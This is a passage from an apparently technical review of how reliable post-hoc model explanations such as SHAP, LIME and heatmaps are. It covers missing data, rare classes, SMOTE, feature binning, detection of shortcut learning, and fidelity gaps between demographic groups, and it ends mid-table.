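Measured by mean squared error, MissForest gave the most accurate predictions, but DIMV preserved the SHAP values best. With 20 percent of the data missing, the two had similar SHAP errors, so choosing by accuracy would have added little SHAP error. Accuracy and SHAP error conflicted more at 80 percent, where filling in the average led to better predictions than DIMV but nearly twice the SHAP error. Latitude was the most important feature in the complete data, but with 20 percent missing, median income ranked first under every imputation method.

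These results do not establish a general trade-off. On images of handwritten digits, missForest was best at recovering the missing pixels and preserving the SHAP values. The house price results also call for some caution because prediction errors were, surprisingly, slightly lower with 80 percent of the values missing than with 40 percent. Part of DIMV's advantage may come from the linear reference model.

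The choice of reference also weakens the paper's conclusion about XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees that accepts missing values without imputation. Vo and colleagues report that using it this way seriously affects explanations. Its SHAP error on the house price data with 20 percent missing was 0.354, the highest of all the methods. But they measured this error against the SHAP values of a linear regression on complete data, and boosted trees would have had different SHAP values even if nothing had been missing.

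Missing values can also make explanations less stable when the model is retrained. Caraker and colleagues simulated two groups of five features, with a correlation of 0.9 within each group, and trained 30 models. With complete data, the order of 12 of the 20 within-group pairs was unstable. Deleting 10 percent of the values at random made all 20 unstable. When the chance of a value being missing depended on the data, deleting 5 percent made 17 or 18 pairs unstable. The researchers attribute the added instability to missing values reducing the effective sample size, which enlarges the Rashomon set.

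### Rare classes

A model that predicts default has to learn how defaulters differ from other borrowers, and it can't do this well from only a few defaulters. Suppose a bank compares the average debt ratio of the two groups. Measured in standard deviations of the debt ratio, the difference has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_0}}$$

where $n_1$ is the number of defaulters and $n_0$ the number of other borrowers. With 1,000 borrowers, this is 0.06 if half of them default, 0.11 if a tenth do, and 0.32 if only 1 percent do. A bank with 100,000 borrowers and a 1 percent default rate has a standard error of 0.03, lower than any of these. The number of defaulters therefore matters more than their share.

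Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2024), in *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets*, tested how rare classes affect explanations, using data on UK residential mortgages from 2016 to 2020. As they made defaults rarer in the data, LIME and SHAP explanations became less stable. They found similar results on two public credit datasets.

In *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring*, Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit (2025) extended the test to more types of model, including logistic regression and neural networks. On each of four credit datasets, they varied the training set's default rate from 1 to 30 percent while keeping its size fixed. At each rate they drew 25 training sets, trained a model on each, and explained its predictions for the same 300 borrowers. They measured how much each feature's importance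 varied relative to its average, and how much its rank varied.

Importances generally became less stable as defaults became rarer, most sharply below a default rate of about 5 percent. Rankings generally did too, but on two of the datasets SHAP's rankings did not become steadily less stable. On Give Me Some Credit, importances also became less stable when the researchers raised the default rate from its original 6.7 percent to 25 percent or more, so rebalancing a dataset doesn't always help.

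The design probably exaggerates the effect of rare defaults somewhat. At a default rate of 30 percent, every training set contains all the available defaulters, so the 25 sets differ only in the borrowers who repaid. This overlap makes the models agree more, as it does in cross-validation. At 1 percent, each set contains a small and mostly different selection of defaulters, about 7 among 700 borrowers on the smallest dataset. Since the training sets had a fixed size, the number of defaulters fell along with their share, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

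Half of the models in this study were cost-sensitive, meaning they were trained to minimize the bank's expected financial loss instead of the usual prediction error. Approving a borrower who defaulted counted as a loss of 75 percent of the loan, and refusing a good borrower counted as a loss of the profit on that loan, adjusted for what the bank could expect to earn by lending to someone else. SHAP importances were less stable for the cost-sensitive models on every dataset and at every default rate. LIME's importances followed the same pattern, but its rankings were not consistently less stable on the smallest dataset.

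Ballegeer and colleagues suggest that the loss function mixes a feature's effect on default with the size of the loan. Another likely reason is that a few large loans dominate training. If 10 of 100 defaulters have loans ten times as large as the others, the 100 carry about as much information as 33 equally weighted defaulters. A cost-sensitive model would then run short of defaulters sooner than an ordinary one, which fits the finding that its explanations deteriorated more as defaults became rarer.

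Features of similar importance can become unstable at much milder imbalances. Caraker and colleagues simulated two groups of five features with a correlation of 0.8 within each group, and again trained 30 models at each class ratio:

| Ratio of rare to common class | Unstable pairs, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1:1 | 7 |
| 1:3 | 19 |
| 1:5 | 20 |
| 1:10 | 20 |
| 1:20 | 20 |

By the formula above, a 1:5 class ratio raises the standard error by only about a third compared with balanced classes. The number of unstable pairs can still jump if many pairs are near the threshold, because each pair counts as either stable or unstable. Even with balanced classes, the least stable pair changed order in 48 percent of model pairs, so its order was already close to random.

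The simulation counted only pairs of strongly correlated features, so it doesn't support Caraker and colleagues' broad conclusion that instability is "essentially universal" in fields such as healthcare and fraud detection, where rare classes are common. A fraud detector may have some features that are much more important than the rest, whose ranking could stay stable even under severe class imbalance.

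### Adding synthetic cases with SMOTE

A common remedy for a rare class is SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique, which creates artificial examples of it. For a defaulter $x$, SMOTE picks another defaulter $x'$ from among the nearest ones and places a new case at a random point on the line between them:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + u(x' - x), \qquad 0 \le u \le 1$$

If one defaulter has a debt ratio of 50 percent and a loan of 48 months, and the other has 60 percent and 36 months, then $u = 0.4$ gives an artificial defaulter with 54 percent and 43.2 months. SMOTE repeats this until the classes are balanced. The new cases give defaulters more influence on the model, but they add no information to what the real cases already contain.

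To measure what this does to explanations, Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, developed a stability index called CIES. It compares the explanation of a case $x$ with the explanations of $K$ slightly altered copies $x'_1, \dots, x'_K$:

$$\text{CIES}(x) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x) - \phi_j(x'_k)|}{\sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x)|}\right)$$

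Here $\phi_j$ is the SHAP value of feature $j$, and the weight $w_j$ is inversely proportional to the feature's rank, so changes in the leading features count most. In the main tests, each numerical value in a copy was the original value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 3 percent of that value. An index of 1 means that the explanation did not change. The bank's linear model would score about 0.94 on the refused applicant's raw values, because its SHAP values correctly follow the small changes in her data.

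The researchers trained four types of tree model with and without SMOTE and computed the average index for 100 test cases. F1 combines the share of rare-class members that the model finds with the share of its rare-class predictions that are correct. The table shows the results for 1,470 employees, of whom 16 percent had left their job, and for the German Credit data, where 30 percent of applicants are bad risks.

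| Dataset | Model | CIES without SMOTE | CIES with SMOTE | F1 without SMOTE | F1 with SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff attrition | LightGBM | 0.936 | 0.700 | 0.375 | 0.448 |
| | Random forest | 0.936 | 0.772 | 0.172 | 0.333 |
| | CatBoost | 0.961 | 0.867 | 0.333 | 0.394 |
| | XGBoost | 0.808 | 0.761 | 0.394 | 0.448 |
| German Credit | LightGBM | 0.930 | 0.905 | 0.561 | 0.574 |
| | Random forest | 0.973 | 0.959 | 0.489 | 0.495 |
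| | CatBoost | 0.969 | 0.956 | 0.594 | 0.638 |
| | XGBoost | 0.894 | 0.910 | 0.604 | 0.615 |

On the staff data, SMOTE improved every model's F1 but made the models' explanations less stable. LightGBM, a program for boosted trees, lost the most stability, and its index fell to zero for some employees. On German Credit, the changes were much smaller. XGBoost's index rose by 0.016, but the confidence intervals with and without SMOTE overlap, so the rise may be due to chance. Across these two datasets and a third, of telephone customers, SMOTE lowered the index in 9 of 12 comparisons.

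The averages without SMOTE can also give too favourable an impression. The random forest on the staff data had a high index of 0.936, but it was very poor at identifying the employees who left, with an F1 of 0.172. Steady explanations of such a model don't help a manager much in finding out why people leave.

Văduva and colleagues attribute LightGBM's fall to the way it grows trees, which may make it sensitive to artificial cases near the boundary between the classes. Another possible cause is that many features in staff data take only whole numbers, such as a satisfaction score from 1 to 4. SMOTE can create an employee with a score of 2.4, and only artificial leavers have such values in the training data. A tree can learn that scores between 2 and 3 are a sign of leaving. The noise in the test then moves a real score of 2 into that range, and the explanation changes sharply. If this happened,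 part of the fall comes from inputs that no real employee could have. The study did not test this, but rounding the artificial and altered values to whole numbers would show how much it matters.

CIES measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes and the model stays the same. The studies of rare classes described above trained new models on the same or resampled data, so their results are not comparable with CIES results. SMOTE could make a single model respond more erratically to small changes in the input while making retrained models agree more closely. This may be why Ihalapathirana and colleagues found that SHAP values for diabetes patients varied less after they balanced the classes with artificial patients.

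### How the coding of features matters

The way analysts represent a feature before training can also affect explanations. Many models can't use a category such as occupation directly, so analysts often replace it with one column per occupation, with a 1 in the column for the person's occupation and 0 in the rest. In US census data this turns occupation into 15 columns, each with its own attribution. An explanation that ranks columns may then rank occupation low because its credit is split among them. LIME adds a further problem if it varies the columns independently, because it can create people with two occupations or none.

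Another common choice is binning, which replaces exact numbers with ranges. Suppose the bank treats every debt ratio between 40 and 80 percent as 60 percent. If the average stays at 30 percent, applicants with ratios of 41 and 79 percent both get a contribution of +0.90, instead of +0.33 and +1.47. The explanations are correct for the values the model receives, but they no longer distinguish between two applicants with very different debt ratios.

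In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) measured how grouping ages into bins affects explanations of a random forest that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel trained the forest on exact ages and kept it fixed, then replaced each age in its input with the midpoint of a bin. There were three, five or ten bins, with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people. With three bins of equal width, for example, everyone below about 41 became 29. Patel explained the predictions for 120 people with SHAP and LIME, and reran both methods on the exact ages to see how much the attributions varied by chance.

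SHAP's attribution to age changed by more than its random variation in all six versions, and the typical change was 2.4 to 59 times as large as that variation. LIME's changes exceeded its random variation in only two versions, both with three bins. This doesn't show that LIME is more reliable, because its attributions varied more from run to run, which makes a change harder to detect, and because a straight line fitted across several bins tends to average out the steps between them.

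Patel proves that explaining the forest with binned ages is the same as explaining the original forest after moving the person's age, and the ages in the background data, to the midpoints of their bins. The SHAP results therefore don't reveal an error in the method either, because SHAP was responding correctly to a different input. Binning changed the predicted class for at most 5.8 percent of people. Depending on the bins, 45 to 94 percent kept the same predicted class but had an unusually large change in SHAP's age attribution. Checking that binning preserves a model's decisions is thus not enough to show that it preserves the explanations.

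The rankings changed much less than the attributions. The median rank correlation between explanations with exact and binned ages never fell below 0.979, and for the typical person the top three features stayed the same. Binning therefore has little effect on a short list of reasons, but more on the estimate of how much age counted.

These results concern one feature of one dataset and a model that was not trained on binned ages. A bank that bins a feature would normally retrain its model. In a smaller test, Patel trained a second forest on binned ages. Age's share of the total attribution changed about twice as much as it had with the fixed forest and five bins. That test changed both the model and the coding, so it can't show how much of the extra change came from retraining.

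## Can an explanation reveal that the training data were biased?

An explanation can reveal a bias in the training data if the model has learned it, but in practice this has worked mainly for people who already suspected the bias. For example, a model may take a shortcut and recognise a disease by the hospital's tag on the X-ray. A faithful explanation would highlight the tag. In experiments, explanations often did, but they also missed less visible signals and highlighted tags that the model ignored. Since 2025, researchers have developed several methods that search for shortcuts automatically, with mixed results.

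### How a model learns a shortcut

A model is likely to learn a shortcut when a simple feature predicts the label almost perfectly in the training data. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a neural network to recognise breast cancer in tissue images from two hospitals. One hospital's images were pinker and the other's more purple. In one version of the data, 98 percent of the healthy samples came from the first hospital and 98 percent of the cancerous ones from the second. A network that used only colour would classify 784 of the 800 training images correctly. If it then memorised the other 16, its training loss would be close to zero, and training would not push it to learn what cancer cells look like.

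The network correctly classified all the training images and 99 percent of the validation images, which had the same bias. On a test set with equal numbers of images from each combination of hospital and diagnosis, it was only 55 percent accurate. In the worst of the four combinations, it classified 9 percent of the images correctly.

Networks rely more on shortcuts that are easier to learn. When the shortcut was the brightness of the background, accuracy on balanced test images was 51 percent, about the same as guessing. When the shortcut was gender, which is harder to extract from a photograph than brightness, the network relied on it less, and its accuracy on a hair colour task averaged 73 percent over the four groups.

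An explanation describes what the model uses, so it might expose a shortcut that an ordinary accuracy test misses. The test misses the shortcut because the test images usually come from the same source as the training images.

### Detections, misses and false alarms

Suppose a hospital buys a model that estimates a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. If the model relies on a hospital tag in the image, an explanation that highlights the tag correctly shows the bias, and one that highlights only the bones misses it. If the model ignores the tag but the explanation highlights it, the explanation is a false alarm, and the hospital may reject a sound model.

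In the best-known early examples, explanations correctly revealed bias in the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. In 2019, researchers found a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. Such models became known as "Clever Hans" classifiers, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unintended cues. Delzer and Bender describe another well-known model that detected pneumonia partly from X-ray markers that differed between hospitals.

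An explanation that correctly highlights a shortcut reveals the bias only to a reader who recognises the feature as a shortcut. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) discusses networks that detected a respiratory infection from chest X-rays. Their heatmaps (images that colour each region by its importance) highlighted both cloudy areas in the lungs and the letters that mark the left and right side of the patient. The networks did use both features, but the heatmaps did not distinguish the symptom from the shortcut. To tell them apart, a reader had to know what radiologists look at and where the images came from.

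The user also has to look at the right images. If 2 percent of a hospital's X-rays carry a tag, a user who checks the heatmaps for 50 randomly chosen X-rays has a 36 percent chance of seeing no tagged ones.

### Testing explanations on planted shortcuts

In many early demonstrations, the researchers knew or suspected the shortcut in advance. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations also help someone who doesn't already know of or suspect a shortcut. They planted shortcuts in three sets of images: X-rays of hands labelled by stage of development, X-rays of knees labelled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each set, they altered the training images of one class by adding a hospital tag, adding vertical stripes, or blurring the background.

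To confirm that a model relied on the planted signal, they computed a spurious score:

$$\text{score} = P\bigl(\hat y(x^{+}) = j \,\bigm|\, \hat y(x) \neq j\bigr)$$

Here $\hat y(x)$ is the model's prediction for an image without the signal, $x^{+}$ is the same image with the signal added, and $j$ is the class that had the signal in training. For example, if the tag was paired with the pre-puberty class in training, the score is the share of X-rays first predicted as another class that change to pre-puberty when a tag is added. The researchers called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

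They then compared explanations in three ways:

- The known-signal measure compares a spurious model's explanation of a tagged image with an ideal one that highlights only the tag. A high value means that the method finds a signal the user knows to look for.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares a spurious and a normal model's explanations of the same untagged image. If they are very similar, a user who sees only untagged images has no warning.
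- The false-alarm measure compares a normal and a spurious model's explanations of the same tagged image. If they are very similar, the normal model will look as if it relies on the tag.

For heatmaps, the researchers used a standard index of visual similarity. They treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They also compared the normal model's heatmaps with the ideal one, which gives the clearest evidence of false alarms:

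| Method | Hands, tag: spurious model | Hands, tag: normal model | Dogs, tag: spurious model | Dogs, tag: normal model | Hands, blur: spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.13 |

All the numbers are similarities to the ideal heatmap. (Integrated gradients adds up the slopes along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it traces the output back to the pixels.)

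All four methods highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it. For the dog photographs, the gradient heatmap was even closer to the ideal for the normal model than for the spurious model. A user who saw a highlighted tag could not have told which model she had. Results for the stripes were similar.

A possible reason is that a tag has sharp edges, and many networks respond to edges in their early layers whether or not the edges affect the prediction. Guided backpropagation had the highest similarity for both types of model, and earlier research found that methods of this type barely depend on a network's later layers. Some of the false alarms may also be partly correct, because the spurious score counts only changes in the predicted class. A tag could shift a normal model's probabilities somewhat without affecting the score.

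The methods did much worse with blur. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the prediction, but blur is a property of the whole background, so even a heatmap that highlighted the background would not show that blur was the reason. A counterfactual image can show this kind of change more directly. Delzer and Bender give the example of a network that learned to recognise smiles partly by how bold a watermark was. To change a prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling", the counterfactual method made the watermark bolder and left the mouth unchanged.

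The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps of untagged images do not reveal the shortcut to the user. Yet for three of the four methods, the two models' heatmaps did differ, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. Retraining alone can also change an explanation, and the paper doesn't compare two normal models, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the shortcut. Either way, a user with only one model has no second heatmap to compare.

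Concept scores and training-point rankings are also less useful to someone who doesn't already suspect a particular bias. Concept scores detected the tag and the stripes, without false alarms, when the researchers tested for them by name, but they did not detect blur. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the scores did not differ significantly between spurious and normal models. Training-point rankings for a tagged image contained more tagged examples if the model was spurious, but a user would have to choose a tagged image to see this. For spurious models, more of the top-ranked examples also came from the same class as the image, which many users would take as a good sign.

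### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge dog-breed classifiers. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and did not tell the other. The table gives the median ratings:

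| What participants saw | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who were told about possible signals and shown concept scores rejected the spurious model. This fits the earlier results, because a concept score gives information about a named concept, and these participants knew which concepts to check.

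The explanations had some effect on the other participants. Among those who had not been told about possible signals, the median rating of the spurious model was 3 with any type of explanation and 4 without one. But participants who saw training examples also gave the normal model a 3, so their caution did not help them tell the models apart. Differences of one point also need careful interpretation, since participants who had been told but saw only predictions preferred the spurious model to the normal one.

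### Do explanations contain information that people can't see?

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that explanations contain more evidence of shortcuts than people notice. They also criticised the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. When they replaced the heatmaps with pure noise in a test with simple shapes, the known-signal measure was still 0.965, compared with 1.000 for ideal heatmaps. The measures also use different scales for different types of explanation, so they cannot show which type is best.

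Their alternative is to train a second classifier, a detector, to tell from an explanation whether the model behind it relies on a shortcut. For each planted signal, they trained 100 models with the shortcut and 100 without it. They trained the detector on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. The Explainer Divergence Score is the detector's accuracy on single explanations. Guessing would score about 50 percent, and the noise heatmaps scored 51 percent.

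| Planted signal | Flat shapes: heatmaps | Flat shapes: training examples | Flat shapes: concepts | 3D shapes: heatmaps | 3D shapes: training examples | 3D shapes: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 80% | 89% | 72% | 100% | 68% | 60% |
| Stripe | 83% | 88% | 71% | 100% | 87% | 72% |
| Noise over the image | 72% | 80% | 74% | 99% | 70% | 57% |

The detector did better than guessing in every case. For the 3D shapes, it was at least 98 percent accurate on heatmaps of images that neither contained the signal nor belonged to the class associated with it, although people could see nothing unusual in these heatmaps. Explanations of ordinary images can therefore contain evidence of a shortcut, at least for simple shapes. This is compatible with the study of 200 people because that study measured what users notice.

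But the result is of little help to a user with only one model. To train the detector, she would need many other models for the same task and would have to know which of them rely on the shortcut. That requires knowing the shortcut and having training data without it. But if she already knows the shortcut, she can test her own model directly by pasting the signal into some images and counting how often the prediction changes.

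A detector would be more useful if it also recognised shortcuts that were not in its training data. To test this, one could train a detector on squares and stripes, for example, and test it on noise. In the reported experiments, however, Cardozo and colleagues trained a separate detector for each signal.

False alarms could also be a problem if few models rely on a shortcut. Suppose 10 of 100 models do, and the detector is right 80 percent of the time for both kinds of model. Given one explanation per model, it would flag 8 of those 10 models and 18 of the other 90, so only 31 percent of the flagged models would rely on a shortcut.

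### Searching for unknown shortcuts

A method that finds shortcuts without being told what to look for would solve the user's main problem. It would also help with removing shortcuts, because most correction methods need to know which training examples contain them. One early approach divides images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as possible concepts. When Adebayo and colleagues tried it, it isolated the hospital tag in only 25 percent of images and did not work for stripes or blur.

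Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, instead groups the heatmaps of a whole dataset by similarity. If a model recognises some horses by their shape and others by a copyright tag, the two kinds of heatmap should form separate clusters. Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on nine versions of five datasets, most of which had only ten images in each of the rarest groups, and obtained usable clusters for five of the nine. The clusters matched the true groups almost perfectly when the shortcut was background brightness, but there were no usable clusters when it was gender. In the watermark data, SpRAy assigned 30 images to one of the rare groups, and only 6 belonged there.

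Standard clustering programs almost never gave usable results, so the researchers drew the clusters by hand on a plot, after trying many settings. They knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have found the same clusters. SpRAy sometimes grouped images by another feature, such as a black bar across some of the tissue samples. The bar appeared only in images of one class, so it could have been a second, accidental shortcut, but the researchers did not test whether the network used it.

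Another approach is to search the training data instead of the model. In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to extract visual concepts from images. To decide whether a concept is essential to a class, they measured how much worse CLIP, a general image model, matched the picture to the class name when the concept was covered up, and how well it recognised the class from the concept alone. Concepts that are not essential but unusually common in a class count as biases. For example, in ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, about 75 percent of the leatherback turtles are on beaches and only 15 percent are underwater.

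On two datasets with known biases, the top ten images ConceptScope retrieved for each bias all contained that bias. On a harder dataset, 73 to 74 percent did, compared with 60 to 67 percent for the best earlier method. ConceptScope's results varied little across four separately trained autoencoders, even though such autoencoders often learn different features.

ConceptScope also reported an average of 2.45 biases per class in real datasets, but this number depends on the threshold. The method flags any non-essential concept that is more than one standard deviation above the average for its class, and most classes will have a few of these. It could also miss a bias that CLIP shares. If CLIP relies on a beach to recognise a turtle, the method will treat the beach as essential. Even when the data are biased, the model may not have learned the bias as a shortcut.

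### Checking whether the model uses the shortcut

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested this last step for text classifiers. In the main task, a classifier decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. A model might therefore learn to predict a contradiction from the word alone.

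UNMASK uses a language model to propose surface patterns in the text and write each one as a short program that returns true or false. It keeps the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another. A language model then rewrites examples to remove each pattern while preserving the correct answer. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls significantly, by more than three percentage points on average, UNMASK flags the pattern as one the classifier relies on.

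Ten patterns passed the statistical tests. The classifier BERT relied on nine of them, and a similar model called RoBERTa relied on six. Neither relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, although this pattern raised the odds of a contradiction tenfold. A search of the training data alone would have ranked it as a serious risk. On a dataset of online comments, both models relied on all ten patterns that UNMASK found, six of which included words for demographic groups.

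To check for false alarms, Ravuru and Srivastava applied UNMASK to film reviews, where words such as "terrible" predict the label because they express the opinion itself. The method tested 13 such patterns and confirmed none as a shortcut. But this test may have been easy to pass, because the rewriting has to preserve the opinion. It probably replaces many of these words with synonyms, and the classifier would respond to a synonym in much the same way.

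UNMASK can find only patterns that a short program can check, which excludes most differences in topic or style. When several patterns occur in the same text, UNMASK usually removes them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on each pattern's effect. The rewriting is also imperfect, though 94 of the 100 rewritten examples checked still had the correct answer.

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) combined many explanations of audio classifiers into a short list of concepts in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*. They masked pieces of each recording to find the moments that affected the classifier most, then silenced the rest. Six audio models described what remained, and a language model extracted the recurring concepts. A concept stayed on the list if at least three of the six audio models supported it.

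They tested this on five classifiers whose training recordings for one class always contained a second sound. The accuracies below are averages over that class and all the others combined:

| Class and second sound | Accuracy with second sound | Accuracy without it | Concepts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94% | 87% | Laughter, applause |
| Car, male speech | 90% | 77% | Male speech, car engine |
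| Liquid, female speech | 85% | 58% | Speaking, water splashing |
| Bird, wind | 89% | 71% | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog, clock | 79% | 80% | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

The accuracies show that the first four classifiers had learned the shortcut. The method named the shortcut in three of these cases and described it only vaguely in the fourth, where it was wind. It correctly reported no clock for the dog classifier, which had not learned to use one. Unlike the detector of Cardozo and colleagues, this method works with a single model. A user who saw "laughter" on the list for applause would know what to investigate.

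The evidence on false alarms is weaker. None of the second sounds appeared on the lists for five comparison models trained without them, but the recordings in those models' datasets didn't contain the second sounds either. Only the clock tests whether the method ignores a sound that is present but unused. One comparison model's list for applause also included "beep" and "explosion". Bolaños and colleagues attribute "beep" to music that the masking had cut off and "explosion" to a misheard crowd. A user would have to listen to the recordings to learn this.

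A third recent method looks for shortcuts inside the model. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) traces which internal concepts contribute to a class in an image classifier, then picks out those that rarely occur with the class in unbiased images. It found that graffiti was a shortcut for freight cars and bird feeders were a shortcut for hummingbirds, both of which earlier researchers had identified. These two examples don't show how many shortcuts the method would miss or how often it would wrongly identify a concept as one.

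The idea of unbiased images is also problematic, because some shortcuts may hold in all the data anyone can collect. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* gives an example from the chest X-rays. The letters marking left and right were no longer useful in images from other sources, so testing the model on those images exposed its reliance on the letters. But one aspect of how patients were positioned had the same relationship with the diagnosis in both datasets. A model that relied on it would pass the same test, and only someone who knew that it was not a sign of disease could recognize the shortcut.

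## Are explanations less reliable for some groups of people?

In most tests, explanations matched the model less well for some groups than for others. The gaps range from a fraction of a percentage point to more than 20 points and are usually larger for neural networks than for linear models. The group with the worse explanations isn't always the minority, and part of a gap can come from differences between the groups' cases rather than from the explanation method.

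### How an average can hide a gap

Suppose the bank explains its classifier with a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates it, and checks how often the two make the same decision. Of 1,000 applicants, 900 belong to group A and 100 to group B. The surrogate agrees with the classifier for 95 percent of group A and 85 percent of group B, so it disagrees for 45 people in A and 15 in B. Overall agreement is high, at 94 percent, but a member of group B is three times as likely as a member of group A to get an explanation that contradicts the classifier's decision.

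Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, define two measures of such a fidelity gap:

$$\Delta = \max_j\,(F - F_j), \qquad \Delta^{\text{group}} = \frac{2}{G(G-1)}\sum_{k<j} |F_k - F_j|$$

Here $F$ is the overall agreement, $F_j$ is the agreement in group $j$, and $G$ is the number of groups. The first measure compares the group with the lowest agreement to the overall agreement and gives 9 points in the example. The second averages the differences between all pairs of groups and gives 10. If the groups were the same size, the first would fall to 5 and the second would stay at 10.

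Dai and colleagues describe how a gap in explanation quality between groups could do harm. Suppose a diagnostic model relies on a shortcut, such as the name of the hospital. If the explanations show this for male patients but wrongly list fever and heart rate for female patients, a doctor who reads them will overrule the model for the men and trust it for the women.

### The first measurements

Balagopalan and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of four datasets. These were Adult (US census records for predicting income), law students' bar exam results, deaths in intensive care, and reoffending by defendants. The table shows the gaps in LIME's agreement with the models, in percentage points:

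| Dataset | Groups | Logistic regression: from average | Logistic regression: between groups | Neural network: from average | Neural network: between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2, by sex | 0.8 | 2.4 | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Bar exam | 5, by race | 2.0 | 1.5 | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| Intensive care | 2, by sex | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending | 2, by race | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

In the Adult dataset, men got the worse explanations. The group with worse explanations was 20.6 points below the other group but only 6.9 below the average, so it must make up about two-thirds of the people, which is the men's share of the dataset.

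The maximum gap between groups in the paper's summary is only 7 percent because it is based on AUROC, which measures whether the surrogate ranks people correctly, regardless of the decision cut-off. For the neural network on Adult, the AUROC gap was 3.0 points, so much of the 20.6-point gap seems to come from people whom the surrogate ranks about correctly but places on the wrong side of the cut-off.

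SHAP had no gap when it used every feature. Its attributions add up to the model's output by design, so this doesn't show that they were equally good for everyone. Gaps appeared once the researchers limited SHAP to a subset of the features, and LIME's gaps grew with fewer features. The researchers also tested surrogates that imitate the whole model. For these surrogates, the worst-served group was up to 13.5 points below average.

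Dai and colleagues tested six attribution methods on the German Credit, student performance and COMPAS datasets. They compared explanations for men and women in the first two and for racial groups in the third. Of their 162 comparisons, 30 showed a statistically significant difference in some aspect of quality, when chance alone would produce about eight. Fidelity, measured by adding noise to the features outside the top five, differed in 11 of 36 comparisons, seven of them with neural networks. Stability under small changes to the input differed in 5 of 36, and consistency between reruns in only 1 of 36. SHAP was among the methods with the most differences, because the fidelity test measures whether a short list captures the important features, not whether the attributions add up.

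The study reports whether the gaps are significant but not their size in points, so its results aren't directly comparable with the table. The noise test can also show a gap when the explanations are equally correct. For logistic regression on German Credit, gradients recovered the model's top features equally well for men and women, yet the noise test showed a significant difference. This is probably because a logistic model's probability changes most when it is near 50 percent, so the same noise has a larger effect in a group with more borderline cases.

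There is little evidence on how such gaps affect real decisions. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who relies on a model and its explanations, and found that larger fidelity gaps led to less equal decisions for men and women. But they took the officer's responses from studies of a different task, so the result is only an illustration.

### Which properties of the data widen the gap

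*What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how explanations can become less accurate for one group. A model predicted yes for majority members when a feature exceeded 5, but for minority members (27 percent of people) only when it exceeded 6. LIME's single boundary was close to 5, so it was nearly right for the majority and wrong for minority members with values between 5 and 6. A linear surrogate could match both thresholds by adding a constant for group membership, but not if the feature counted in favour of one group and against the other.

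Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, tested several possible causes by changing one property of simulated data at a time. The data described 20,000 people in two groups, one of which they called disadvantaged. They used LIME to explain a logistic regression and a four-layer neural network. The table gives the difference in agreement between the groups, in percentage points. The models had each person's group as an input only in the second row.

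| Change in the data | Neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged group's share of training data falls from 50% to 5% | 0.19 → 0.19 | 0.21 → 0.23 |
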